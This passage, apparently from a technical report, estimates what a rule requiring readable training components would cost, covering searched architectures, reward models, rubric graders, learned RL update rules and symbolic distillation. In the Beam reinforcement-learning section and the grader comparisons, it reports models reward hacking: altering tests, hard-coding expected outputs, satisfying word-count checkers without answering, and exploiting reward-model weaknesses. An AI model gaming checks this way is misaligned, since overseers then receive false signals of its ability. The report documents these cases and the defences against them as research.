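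The team never trained most of these models. It trained each replacement part separately to reproduce the output of the part it would replace, which meant roughly $(6 + 9) \times 80 = 1{,}200$ small training jobs at most. To score a part, the team put it into the original model, left everything else unchanged, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. If $s_{ij}$ is that damage for version $j$ of layer $i$, and $t_{ij}$ is its running time, the search solves

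$$\min_{x}\; \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le T, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \;\text{ for each layer } i$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 for the chosen version and 0 for the others, and $T$ is the time allowed. There are further limits on memory. Standard software finds a good solution in seconds. The calculation assumes that the damage from separate replacements adds up, which is only roughly true, so a last stage trains the assembled model to imitate the original on 45 billion tokens. That is 0.3 percent of the text used to train the original.

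The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, generated 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per second per GPU as the original, depending on input and output lengths. It kept 98.4 percent of the original's accuracy on average. The method reduces compute only in inference. Training took slightly more compute, because the developer needs the original model first.

Here search clearly beat random choice. Bercovich and colleagues built a model from randomly chosen parts in the same library, under the same speed limit, and trained both it and Nemotron-51B on 10 billion more tokens. The random model averaged 74.0 on two benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for Nemotron-51B and 85.5 for the original model. A simpler search that went through the layers one at a time also did much worse than Nemotron-51B. However, the random baseline was a single design, while random search as Li and Talwalkar use the term would have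 tried many designs and kept the best.

Comparing speed with the original 70-billion-parameter model overstates the benefit of the search, since a developer can also get a faster model by training a smaller one. Another experiment in the paper allows a rough correction. Puzzle turned an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a model about as fast as Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama on a consumer graphics card. Its combined benchmark score was 74.0, compared with 70.4 for Meta's 3-billion-parameter model and 76.4 for the 8-billion-parameter one. If score falls linearly with the logarithm of speed between Meta's two models, an ordinary Llama that scored 74.0 would generate about 4,200 tokens per second. The searched model generated 5,856, or 1.4 times as many. This estimate relies on a line drawn through only two points, and it credits the search with any benefit from imitating a larger model.

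### Jet-Nemotron and the 47-fold speedup

Much larger speedups are possible when a model processes long documents. In ordinary, or "full", attention, the model stores numbers for every earlier token and uses all of them each time it generates a new one. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory, which is much faster for long texts but tends to lose details. Hybrid models use full attention in a few layers and linear attention in the rest.

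In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a full-attention model, into a hybrid. They built a supernet in which every layer could use full attention or an alternative, then searched for the best places to keep full attention. The final model keeps it only in the two layers that mattered most for retrieving facts from a text. This placement worked better than spacing the full-attention layers evenly. Two more layers attend to a limited window.

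With 64,000 tokens of context, the 2-billion-parameter Jet-Nemotron generated 2,885 tokens per second on one GPU, which Gu and colleagues report as 47 times the speed of Qwen3-1.7B. It also scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 39.0 to 37.8. Its starting model was already four times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B, so Jet-Nemotron was about 12 times as fast as the model it started from. The speedup over Qwen3-1.7B was smaller with less context. With 4,000 tokens, Jet-Nemotron generated text 15.6 times as fast and processed its input only 1.14 times as fast.

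Very little of this speed comes from the search. People invented linear attention, and Gu and colleagues tested several existing kinds before designing their own, JetBlock. The only search at this stage was a comparison of nine settings for the layer's dimensions. With full attention in the same places, the options performed as follows:

| Linear-attention layer | Tokens per second | MMLU | Mathematics |
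|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 3,220 | 51.5 | 26.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2,980 | 55.6 | 32.3 |
| JetBlock | 2,885 | 56.3 | 32.8 |
| JetBlock with searched dimensions | 2,883 | 58.1 | 34.9 |

The existing layers were slightly faster, and the search improved accuracy at about the same speed. Some of that gain probably comes from a larger model. In the comparison on Gated DeltaNet, the chosen dimensions increased the model from 1.64 billion to 1.84 billion parameters.

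The placement of full-attention layers may matter more for speed, because those layers use most of the memory on long texts. If a hybrid with evenly spaced full-attention layers needed four of them to match Jet-Nemotron's accuracy, it would use about twice as much memory and might run at half the speed. Gu and colleagues compare the accuracy of the two placements at equal numbers of layers, so a speedup of up to 2 times over a hand-designed hybrid is a guess.

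Gu and colleagues estimate no saving in training. Their finished model needed 400 billion tokens beyond those used for Qwen2.5, and they concede that the design might not be the best for training from scratch. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), which describes another search for small hybrids, reports accuracy at least 1.21 percentage points above other models of about 500 million parameters. Converting this gain in accuracy at a given size into a saving in compute would require a scaling curve.

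### Language-model agents as architects

A conventional search is limited to the options its designers listed. A language model can write new code, which in principle removes the limit. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose a change to a linear-attention layer, write the code, fix errors and analyse the results. Each proposal starts from one of the best designs so far, and the system supplies relevant ideas from about 100 papers. Each design's score combines its loss, its benchmark results and a language model's opinion of it.

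ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million parameters, using about 10,000 GPU-hours. The baseline was DeltaNet, a hand-designed linear-attention layer that corrects its memory according to how badly it predicted each new token. It was not hard to beat, since 1,350 designs, or 76 percent, did better. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters, and 105 of them beat the baselines. They also trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

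The best of the five finalists averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet over 14 tests, nearly three times the lead of Mamba2, the strongest hand-designed competitor. All five together averaged 0.56 points more than DeltaNet and 0.22 more than Mamba2. Differences this small could easily be noise. Gated DeltaNet, an improved version of DeltaNet, finished 0.58 points behind the original, mostly because it scored 6.6 points lower on one test of yes-or-no questions.

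Perplexity gives a steadier comparison. On Wikipedia text, the finalists' average loss was 1.04 percent below Mamba2's. At an exponent of 0.05, that would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.23. But because the finalists route each token through several parallel paths, they processed an average of 12.5 percent fewer tokens per second in training than Mamba2, which lowers the gain to 1.08. They were also 18 to 32 percent slower than DeltaNet and used more memory. At reading long inputs, the finalists were about as fast as Mamba2 and roughly half as fast as DeltaNet, so any saving is limited to training, where it is small.

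Given what happened in image recognition, the obvious control is a random search over variations on DeltaNet with the same number of runs. Xu and colleagues instead compare ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose agent system, over 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch lowered the training loss by 6.4 percent and OpenEvolve by 0.9 percent. This shows that a specialised system of agents beats a generic one, but doesn't test whether either beats random search. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) uses more informative controls for an agent that redesigns small molecular transformers. One samples random architectures. Another lets the agent change only hyperparameters, to separate the effect of architecture from that of tuning.

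*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) suggests that language models work best at the beginning of a search. Their proposals improved quickly and then levelled off, and a conventional search starting from that point made further progress. The paper attributes the plateau to language models proposing each design almost independently, without systematically testing how design choices interact. In its controls, most of the gain came from the architecture rather than the training recipe.

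*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a search that evaluated only 63 candidates, far fewer than ASI-Arch did. The winner adds a second memory to a recent version of Gated DeltaNet. This memory provides the same context to every token, and the main memory learns whatever the new one failed to predict. The paper reports that the design remained effective at 1.3 billion parameters when compared with three hand-designed layers. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) adds little independent evidence on architecture because it probably describes the same search as ASI-Arch, with the same 1,773 rounds and 105 successful designs.

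### What a legibility rule would reach

A reviewer can read every architecture described here. Squared ReLU is one line of code, and Nemotron-51B's irregular layout is a list of 80 layers. No searcher runs during training, so a rule against runtime neural components would not affect these designs. The reviewer may still not know why a design works. David So and colleagues found squared ReLU by trial and partly explain its success by its similarity to hand-designed functions such as SwiGLU. But Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU in 2020, offered no explanation for why it works. A rule requiring such explanations would ban much of the standard transformer along with the searched designs.

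A rule based on a design's origin, such as a ban on designs that AI systems proposed, would cover ASI-Arch's layers but would be hard to justify by what those layers contain. A language model that classified the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs by source traced 52 percent to human papers and only 10 percent to original invention. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a developer could copy a layer found by search by hand.

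Readers can miss mistakes even in readable code. A layer that accidentally lets a model see the next token will have a very low loss but be useless. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by changing later tokens to check that the results for earlier tokens stayed the same, and by discarding any design whose loss was more than 10 percent below the baseline's. Such tests are probably a better safeguard for a complicated layer than reading the code alone.

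The rule would affect how Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron transfer a model's abilities to a new architecture. Both train the new model to imitate the old one. The old model's outputs steer training, so it is a runtime neural component. Bercovich and colleagues tried training the assembled Nemotron-51B on ordinary text prediction instead. After 5 billion tokens, its average score had fallen from 82.6 to 77.8, whereas imitation raised it to 84.2. A strict rule would therefore allow the new architecture but ban the inexpensive way to transfer abilities to it, and the developer might have to train the new design from scratch.

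### Gains in training and in inference

For training, the compute-equivalent gain of searched architectures over the best hand-designed ones is about 1.0, with a plausible range of 0.85 to 1.1. The low end comes from squared ReLU performing worse than SwiGLU at 30 billion parameters, and the high end from ASI-Arch's finalists at 1.3 billion. ASI-Arch's designs have beaten only other kinds of linear attention, so they may not improve on a good hybrid or a transformer with full attention.

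The inference gain is probably a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2. This estimate is based mainly on Puzzle's comparison with smaller models from the same family. The gain doesn't count toward the extra pretraining compute a ban would require, but part of it could carry over to reinforcement learning, where much of the compute is used to generate the model's own attempts. If the rule allows searched designs but bans imitation of a trained model, the developer would have to pretrain a new model to keep the inference gain.

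## Reward models and learned update rules in reinforcement learning

A reward model scores answers throughout reinforcement learning, whereas an architecture found by automated search is only code by the time training starts. A literal ban on neural components that run during training would therefore remove reward models, along with the general-purpose language models that developers prompt to act as graders. Both are standard in post-training, so an estimate that omitted them would understate what developers would lose under a legibility rule. Networks that replace the learning algorithm itself are much rarer and have so far been used mainly to train agents in games and simulations.

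### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of two answers to the same request. It takes a request and one answer as input and outputs a score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses $A$ is 73 percent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose $A$ and 1.31 if the person chose $B$. After training on many comparisons, the network can score answers that nobody has compared.

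The language model then writes a group of answers to each request, and the reward model scores them. GRPO, a common training method, turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become advantages of about 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely.

PPO, which predates GRPO, trains a value network to predict future reward. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this network is typically about as large as the language model, and describes it as unnecessary for language models. GRPO replaces the network with the group's average reward, which saves memory and compute. A ban on value networks would therefore have little effect on developers who already use GRPO.

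### When a program can check the answer

The same formula works if the reward comes from a program that runs unit tests or compares a final answer with the correct one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. A program gives the same score every time and uses almost no compute. The developer also knows exactly what it rewards.

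But programs can be too strict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a checker that rejected four correct pairs of numbers because the model had put each pair in a separate box. A language model used as the judge accepted them, but also gave credit for a set that was only partly correct. The paper's method, HERO, bases the reward on the program's result and uses a model's scores to add finer distinctions.

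*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based checkers with model-based graders in mathematics training. The rule-based checkers often rejected correct answers, especially as the model being trained got stronger. The model-based graders were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training, so rewards could rise without a matching improvement in mathematics. Graders that output a verdict directly were more robust than those that wrote out their reasoning. A legibility rule could therefore favor the less robust graders, because reviewers could read their reasoning.

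How much a model grader adds depends on how hard the answers are to verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with each type of reward and found little difference on a dataset with many numerical competition answers. A strong model grader became very important for harder cases, such as complex mathematical expressions that can be written in many equivalent ways.

A rough calculation suggests what a strict checker could cost. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and the checker rejects a tenth of the correct solutions at random. The learning signal shrinks by 10 percent while the noise barely changes, so an equally clear signal needs more attempts by a factor of

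$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{0.9^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.22$$

Many rejections are due to formatting, which a model can learn to get right. A compute-equivalent gain of 1.0 to 1.2 from model graders therefore seems reasonable for tasks with numerical answers or good unit tests. This gain applies only to the compute used for reinforcement learning on those tasks.

### Rubrics make the criteria readable

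Open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer for a program to match. Developers increasingly write a rubric for each request, a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

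where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets it. Negative weights mark things to avoid. Suppose a rubric gives 3 to stating the correct dose, 1 to listing side effects and −2 to recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. An answer that states the dose, omits the side effects and avoids the combination gets $(3 + 2)/6$, or 0.83.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a checkable reward is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program can test. When the criteria are more subjective, a reviewer can read the rubric and object to a weight, but can't tell from it how the grader will judge, for example, whether an explanation is clear. Olmo's privacy screen has the same weakness.

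Some methods move even more of the process into networks. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write the rubrics and another to apply them, using people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges at once and makes their disagreement part of the training signal. It notes that earlier work treated the choice of judge as a fixed implementation detail. That choice matters to a reviewer because a different judge can change the reward while the rubric stays the same.

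### How Reflection graded Beam's answers

Reflection's pipeline for Beam shows how common these graders have become. The reinforcement-learning campaign produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. Reflection trained one "expert" model for reasoning and work with tools, and another for accuracy, safety, following instructions and conversation. The source of the reward depended on the task:

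| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Competitive programming | Program: 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Mathematics | Program: symbolic comparison with the known answer |
| Questions on long documents built from a database | Program: comparison with the known answer |
| Science | Language model compares the answer with the known one |
| Web search | Exact match, with a language model for answers that don't match |
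| Software engineering | Tests, then a language model that looks for cheating |
| Limits on length, format or wording | Program and language model must both accept |
| Reports, spreadsheets and presentations | Language model applies a weighted rubric |
| Open-ended conversation | Reward model compares the answer with a fixed reference answer |

Only three of these nine rows use no model. Even in software engineering, where tests provide a readable reward, a solution can pass by altering the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Reflection therefore had a language model inspect the solutions that passed, and gave no credit for correctness to those it flagged. The team updated this grader's instructions during the run as the model being trained found new ways to cheat. Some of the other safeguards were ordinary engineering, such as running the tests in a separate environment and deleting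 later commit history from the repositories.

Checking with a program alone also failed for instructions such as a length limit. Reflection found that the model learned to satisfy the checker while avoiding the actual request. A program that counts words can't check whether a 50-word reply answers the question, so Reflection also required a language model's approval. Scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose 24.7 percent during training, but Reflection doesn't report how much of the gain depended on the language model.

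A program could grade the mathematics problems partly because the team dropped those it couldn't check, which were proofs and questions with several separate answers. The team also extended the program to accept more notations. For science, the team rewrote questions to specify units and precision, because graders were inconsistent about whether 3.51 m/s matched a reference answer of 3.5 m/s. A program could probably grade many of the rewritten questions too. Science made up about 35 percent of the mathematics and science pool, so a ban might remove fewer tasks than the table suggests.

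The last stage would be harder to keep. Reflection merged the two experts by having a third model write answers and learn to match an expert's probabilities at each token. The experts' outputs were the only training signal, so a strict rule would ban this step. The developer could instead train one model on both sets of tasks, but Reflection doesn't report comparing the two approaches.

### Quality that compute may not buy back

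For conversation, Reflection used a generative reward model, a language model that writes a verdict. It compared each answer with a reference answer on nine attributes, such as correctness, focus and tone, and then chose one of five preference levels.

The team collected new human ratings on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks to keep its graders in line with people's judgement. As the model improved, the raters' priorities shifted from coverage toward focus, so a reward model fitted once would have become outdated.

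The model improved briefly under the first training recipe, then collapsed as it exploited the reward model's weaknesses. Under the second recipe, it stopped improving early. The third recipe added stronger judges, better reference answers and penalties for the exploits, and the model kept improving throughout. An automated evaluation predicted that the finished Beam would win 56.5 percent of comparisons with GLM-5.2, a rival model, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3 percent.

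Reflection also reports that improvements to the supervised stage, in which the model imitates example conversations, had raised its estimated win rate from 24 to 37 percent against GLM-5.2, the model that anchors the scale. The rate rose to about 56 percent after reinforcement learning began. This later gain can't be attributed to the reward model alone, because the training had other goals and the final figure is for the merged model. But a developer who had to stop at imitation might have a model that loses most comparisons with a rival instead of winning most of them.

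This loss can't be stated as a legibility tax, because that measure only works if some amount of compute would let the readable pipeline catch up. More attempts don't help if nothing can score them, and people could score a few thousand answers but not 100 million. A developer could train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, as the Olmo team did in one stage, with no reward model during training. But the pairs cover only answers that already exist, and the model's own answers change as it learns. A larger model or better examples to imitate might also recover some of the quality. Nobody has measured how much these alternatives recover together, so the loss for open-ended tasks has to be stated as a loss of quality. In Beam's case, the gap is up to about 19 percentage points in win rate.

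A rule could exempt graders because developers can check the graders' outputs against human judgments. Beam's close match with human raters shows that this can work, but the collapse of the first recipe shows that developers have to keep checking during training.

### DiscoRL learns the update rule

A reward model scores an answer, and an update rule determines how the score changes the model. In most reinforcement learning, people write the update rule. DQN, a well-known algorithm for playing video games, trains a network to estimate the future reward from each action, with the target

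$$\text{target} = \text{reward} + \gamma \times \text{best estimate for the next state}$$

With a reward of 1, a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a next estimate of 10, the target is 10.9.

DiscoRL replaces such formulas with a network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in *Nature*, describe a "meta-network" that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input. It outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and for a set of extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. In simplified form, the agent's weights $\theta$ change by

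$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \big[ D(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat{y}, y_\theta) \big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $y_\theta$ are the agent's action probabilities and predictions, $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the meta-network's targets, $D$ measures the difference between them and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Many agents learn from its targets, each in its own environment. The program then measures how much reward the agents earn and backpropagates through their updates to compute a meta-gradient, as in DataRater, which shows how the meta-network should change. When this process ends, developers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

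An earlier version of the idea, Learned Policy Gradient, was trained only on toy environments but could still learn to play Atari games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), which reports this result, claims only "non-trivial performance" on those games.

DiscoRL used far more varied training. The team meta-trained the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It tested the rule on ProcGen's 16 games and DMLab-30's 30 three-dimensional tasks, then added these 46 environments to the training set for a second rule, Disco103. Both rules performed well on three unseen games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. According to the project page, DiscoRL beats or competes with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and adding more environments improved it. The Atari test used new agents, but the rule had been fitted to those same games, so the results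 on unseen environments are better evidence of a general gain.

Meta-training took a lot of compute, though much less than VeLO's. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that Disco103 used 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours, or about 170 core-months, compared with VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months on different hardware. Disco57 reached its best result after about 600 million steps on each game, or 34 billion in all, which equals about 170 ordinary Atari runs if each takes 200 million steps. A rule that halved the experience needed would save 100 million steps per run, so it would take about 340 runs to save as many steps as meta-training used, not counting the extra compute for meta-gradients.

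### Outside tests of Disco103

Gaspard, an independent researcher, compared the released Disco103 with DQN on six tasks. Each result is the average score of five agents after 4 million steps, and higher is better:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

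Disco103 won on two tasks, and on Seaquest its lead was small compared with the variation between agents. Unlike in the original Atari test, the agents were small networks that received the game's memory instead of images, and they trained for far fewer steps. The results suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those used to discover it.

Gaspard's own attempt to meta-train a rule on random games generated by neural networks took 616 GPU-hours. The trained rule did better than its untrained version on all six tasks but worse than DQN on every one.

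*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) also found that the ranking varied by task. On a continuous version of a ball-catching game, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but on a tracking task DQN led by 0.96 to 0.73. When Luo reversed the effects of the actions partway through training, Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN, but it did slightly worse once both algorithms stored the same amount of past experience. That amount is a readable setting, separate from the learned rule.

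The same experiments show how hard it is to review such a rule, because they revealed something a reviewer could not have learned by reading the weights. Disco103 carries an internal memory from one update to the next. Luo repeatedly reset this memory to zero and found that it helps the rule cope with very small rewards. With its memory intact, Disco103 learned the catching game when rewards were multiplied by anything from a thousandth to a thousand, but with the resets it learned only when the multiplier was between 1 and a thousand.

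Disco103 had mixed results in cooperative tasks against MAPPO, a hand-designed multi-agent algorithm. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, found that MAPPO did better in short navigation runs, while Disco103 did better in runs eight times as long. In Overcooked, a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

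### Update rules for language models

No published work appears to have tested DiscoRL on a language model. One obstacle is that meta-gradients require backpropagation through the agent's updates, which takes far more memory for a language model than for a game-playing agent. Another is that the readable rules for language models are still improving, sometimes by becoming simpler. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed GRPO's limits on how far each update can move the model, and the simpler rule did better on 17 of 27 tasks. However, removing the comparison with the group's average made training unstable.

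Automated methods can also search for better formulas directly. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents tested 64 variations on GRPO and found some that substantially improved results in mathematics. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) includes update functions, a few lines long, that a language model proposed. Discovered Policy Optimisation turned a learned rule into a formula.

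For language models, the compute-equivalent gain of a neural update rule over a readable one is 1.0 for now, because no known pipeline uses a neural rule. In games, the gain may be well above 1 in environments like those used to discover the rule, but it was below 1 on several simple tasks in outside tests.

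## Readable results of automated search

Under a legibility rule, developers could still use neural networks or automated search during research, as long as they put only a readable result in the pipeline. The legibility tax then depends on how much of the gain that result keeps. Researchers have tried this approach with optimizers, reinforcement-learning rules and data filters.

### Lion, an optimizer found by program search

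In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer in the form of a short program. Each candidate computed an update from the weights, the gradient and the learning rate, and could use any of 45 common mathematical functions. Like the search behind Primer, this one was evolutionary. It began with a thousand copies of AdamW and made random changes, such as inserting a statement, deleting one or altering a constant. Starting from AdamW mattered, because the best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

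The software scored a program by using it to train a small model, which took at most 20 minutes on one chip. About nine in ten programs were equivalent to earlier ones, so the software could skip them. The full search took about 3,000 TPU-days, compared with about 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO on different chips. Programs that did well on the small tasks often did worse on larger ones, so the team retested the promising ones on progressively larger tasks and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

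The program that the team chose still contained several unnecessary steps. It computed a hyperbolic cosine and then overwrote the result, and removing an arcsine and a limit on the gradient did not lower quality. Three other lines divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the sign. After simplification, the team had Lion:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

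$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient $g_t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. Apart from weight decay, each step moves every weight by the same distance, either up or down.

A reviewer can work out any step by hand. If the running average is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.1, then $c_t$ is $0.018 - 0.010 = 0.008$, and the weight moves down. If the gradient were −0.3, $c_t$ would be −0.012 and the weight would move up. A reviewer can also check the simplification. The original program updated its average in two steps, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Their product is 0.997, which corresponds to a memory of about 330 steps. Lion uses a rounder value, 0.99, which gives a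 memory of about 100 steps.

In image recognition, Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer with 87 million parameters from 75.5 to 77.4 percent, though the gain was only 0.65 points with strong data augmentation. After pretraining on 300 million photographs, a model trained with Lion matched a larger one trained with AdamW while using a third of the compute.

Lion's results for language depended on the dataset. On two small academic datasets, it reached AdamW's perplexity up to twice as fast. The team then trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from a much larger dataset, comparing Lion with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Perplexity was the same with both optimizers throughout training. The largest model scored slightly higher with Lion on 21 language-understanding tasks (61.7 versus 61.3), but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity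 arguably more reliable. Measured by perplexity, Lion's compute-equivalent gain was about 1.0.

In Wen and colleagues' later benchmark, which included Lion, the methods that adjust each weight separately had an average gain below 1.2. Lion also stores only one running average, where AdamW stores two, and its steps ran 2 to 15 percent faster in the original tests. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that Google uses Lion in a model that predicts ad clicks. According to the survey, the abrupt sign function can cause convergence problems in some models, and one variant uses the smoother arctangent instead.

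*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a second evolutionary search that also found sign-based updates, though its optimizer kept some of Adam's scaling and the search used training runs of only 500 steps. The similar result makes it less likely that Lion's main idea was a fluke of one search. But neither search started with a better neural optimizer and gave up some of its gain for readability, so neither shows how much performance is lost by requiring a readable optimizer.

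### Turning a learned optimizer into a formula

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, measured this loss directly. They meta-trained a network as an optimizer, ran it on training tasks, and recorded its inputs and outputs. They then used symbolic regression, which evolves formulas to fit data, to find one that gave nearly the same outputs. This method, called symbolic distillation, leaves the hard part of the search to the network, because training a network is much easier than evolving a formula.

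For their best network, the resulting formula was

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{\tau=0}^{L} W_{k,\tau}\;\gamma\tanh\!\left(\frac{x_{k,\,t-\tau}}{\gamma}\right)$$

The inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are three rescaled versions of the gradient, and $\tau$ counts steps into the past. The function $\gamma\tanh(x/\gamma)$ leaves small values almost unchanged and stops large ones from exceeding $\gamma$. The network had therefore learned something close to a weighted average of recent gradients with a limit on extreme values, two ideas engineers were already using. Somebody still has to take the weights $W$ on trust, and there are about 60 of them with the 20 past steps the team normally used.

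Zheng and colleagues meta-trained the networks on one small image classifier and tested them on a deeper one. The final loss was 0.08 with the best network and 0.09 with the formula distilled from it, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. For three simpler networks, distillation also raised the loss by only 0.01 or 0.02. For the fifth, it raised the loss from 0.19 to 0.33. That network was the most complex of the five, measured by the length and variety of the simplest formula that could approximate it.

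The formula fit the best network with an $R^2$ of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. The imperfect fit may reflect the limits of symbolic regression as much as any learned behaviour the formula leaves out. When Zheng and colleagues applied the same procedure to Adam, whose formula they knew, the fit was only 0.89 and the result contained spurious terms.

The team then tuned the formula's constants on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters. With the formula, the classifier reached 95.40 percent accuracy on a standard dataset, compared with 95.31 percent for the best of twelve settings of a simple hand-designed optimizer. That lead is too small to mean much, but the original networks could not be tested on ResNet-50 because they needed too much memory. For larger models, the formula was therefore more useful than the network it came from.

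### Discovered Policy Optimisation

People can also do the distillation by hand. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) started from PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. PPO uses the ratio $r$ of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and the advantage $A$, which measures whether the action turned out better or worse than expected. It encourages the agent to take better-than-expected actions more often, but only until $r$ reaches a fixed limit.

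The team replaced this limit with a penalty computed by a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units. It meta-trained the network for two days on four GPUs, using a single simulated robot called Ant. The learned rule also beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots. The researchers then plotted the penalty, picked out the two patterns that seemed to matter most, and wrote a formula for them:

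$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - 2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & A \ge 0\\[4pt] \text{ReLU}\big(\log(r)A - 0.6\tanh(\log(r)A/0.6)\big) & A < 0\end{cases}$$

The agent maximizes $rA - f(r,A)$, so the derivative of this expression shows how strongly the rule pushes $r$ up or down. For a good action that has already become more likely, the push is

$$\frac{A}{\cosh^2\big((r-1)A/2\big)}$$

If the action's probability has doubled, the push is 0.79 for an advantage of 1 but only 0.54 for an advantage of 3. The rule therefore pushes less on actions that look extremely good, which is sensible because extreme advantages often come from estimation errors. For a bad action with an advantage of −1, the rule lowers the probability to about 56 percent of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further. This keeps the agent from giving up too early on actions that look bad at first.

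The formula matched the network and beat PPO on most tasks, with ten runs per task and no retuning. It kept essentially all of the measured gain even though it left out part of what the network had learned, a set of sharp spikes near $r = 1$. Adding the spikes did not help. Lu and colleagues caution that both the network and the formula may have adapted to details of the underlying PPO code.

The conversion was feasible partly because the network's inputs were all functions of $r$ and $A$, so its behaviour could be shown on a two-dimensional plot. The team had left out other inputs partly to keep the analysis manageable. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* reports that symbolic distillation does not scale well to algorithms with many inputs or with a memory. Even when it works, accuracy and simplicity can conflict. The researchers consistently got better results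 from the formula that matched the network most closely than from one chosen for both accuracy and simplicity.

VeLO and DiscoRL's rule have a memory and many inputs, so they would probably be hard to convert. Celo2 would be easier, but its network barely improves on Muon, so there is little gain to preserve. Asking a language model to write the algorithm may be a better way to get readable code. The same comparison of methods found that this works well when the model starts from a good existing algorithm. Such searches usually test tens of candidates, while the search that produced Lion tested tens of thousands.

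### Beam's filter rules

Data filters are a more important case, because quality classifiers have larger gains than learned optimizers. For Beam, Reflection used a language model's judgement to find filtering rules that don't need the language model once they are in place. It had the model rate several thousand documents in each domain from 0 to 4, then measured how well a candidate rule $F$ separated good text from bad:

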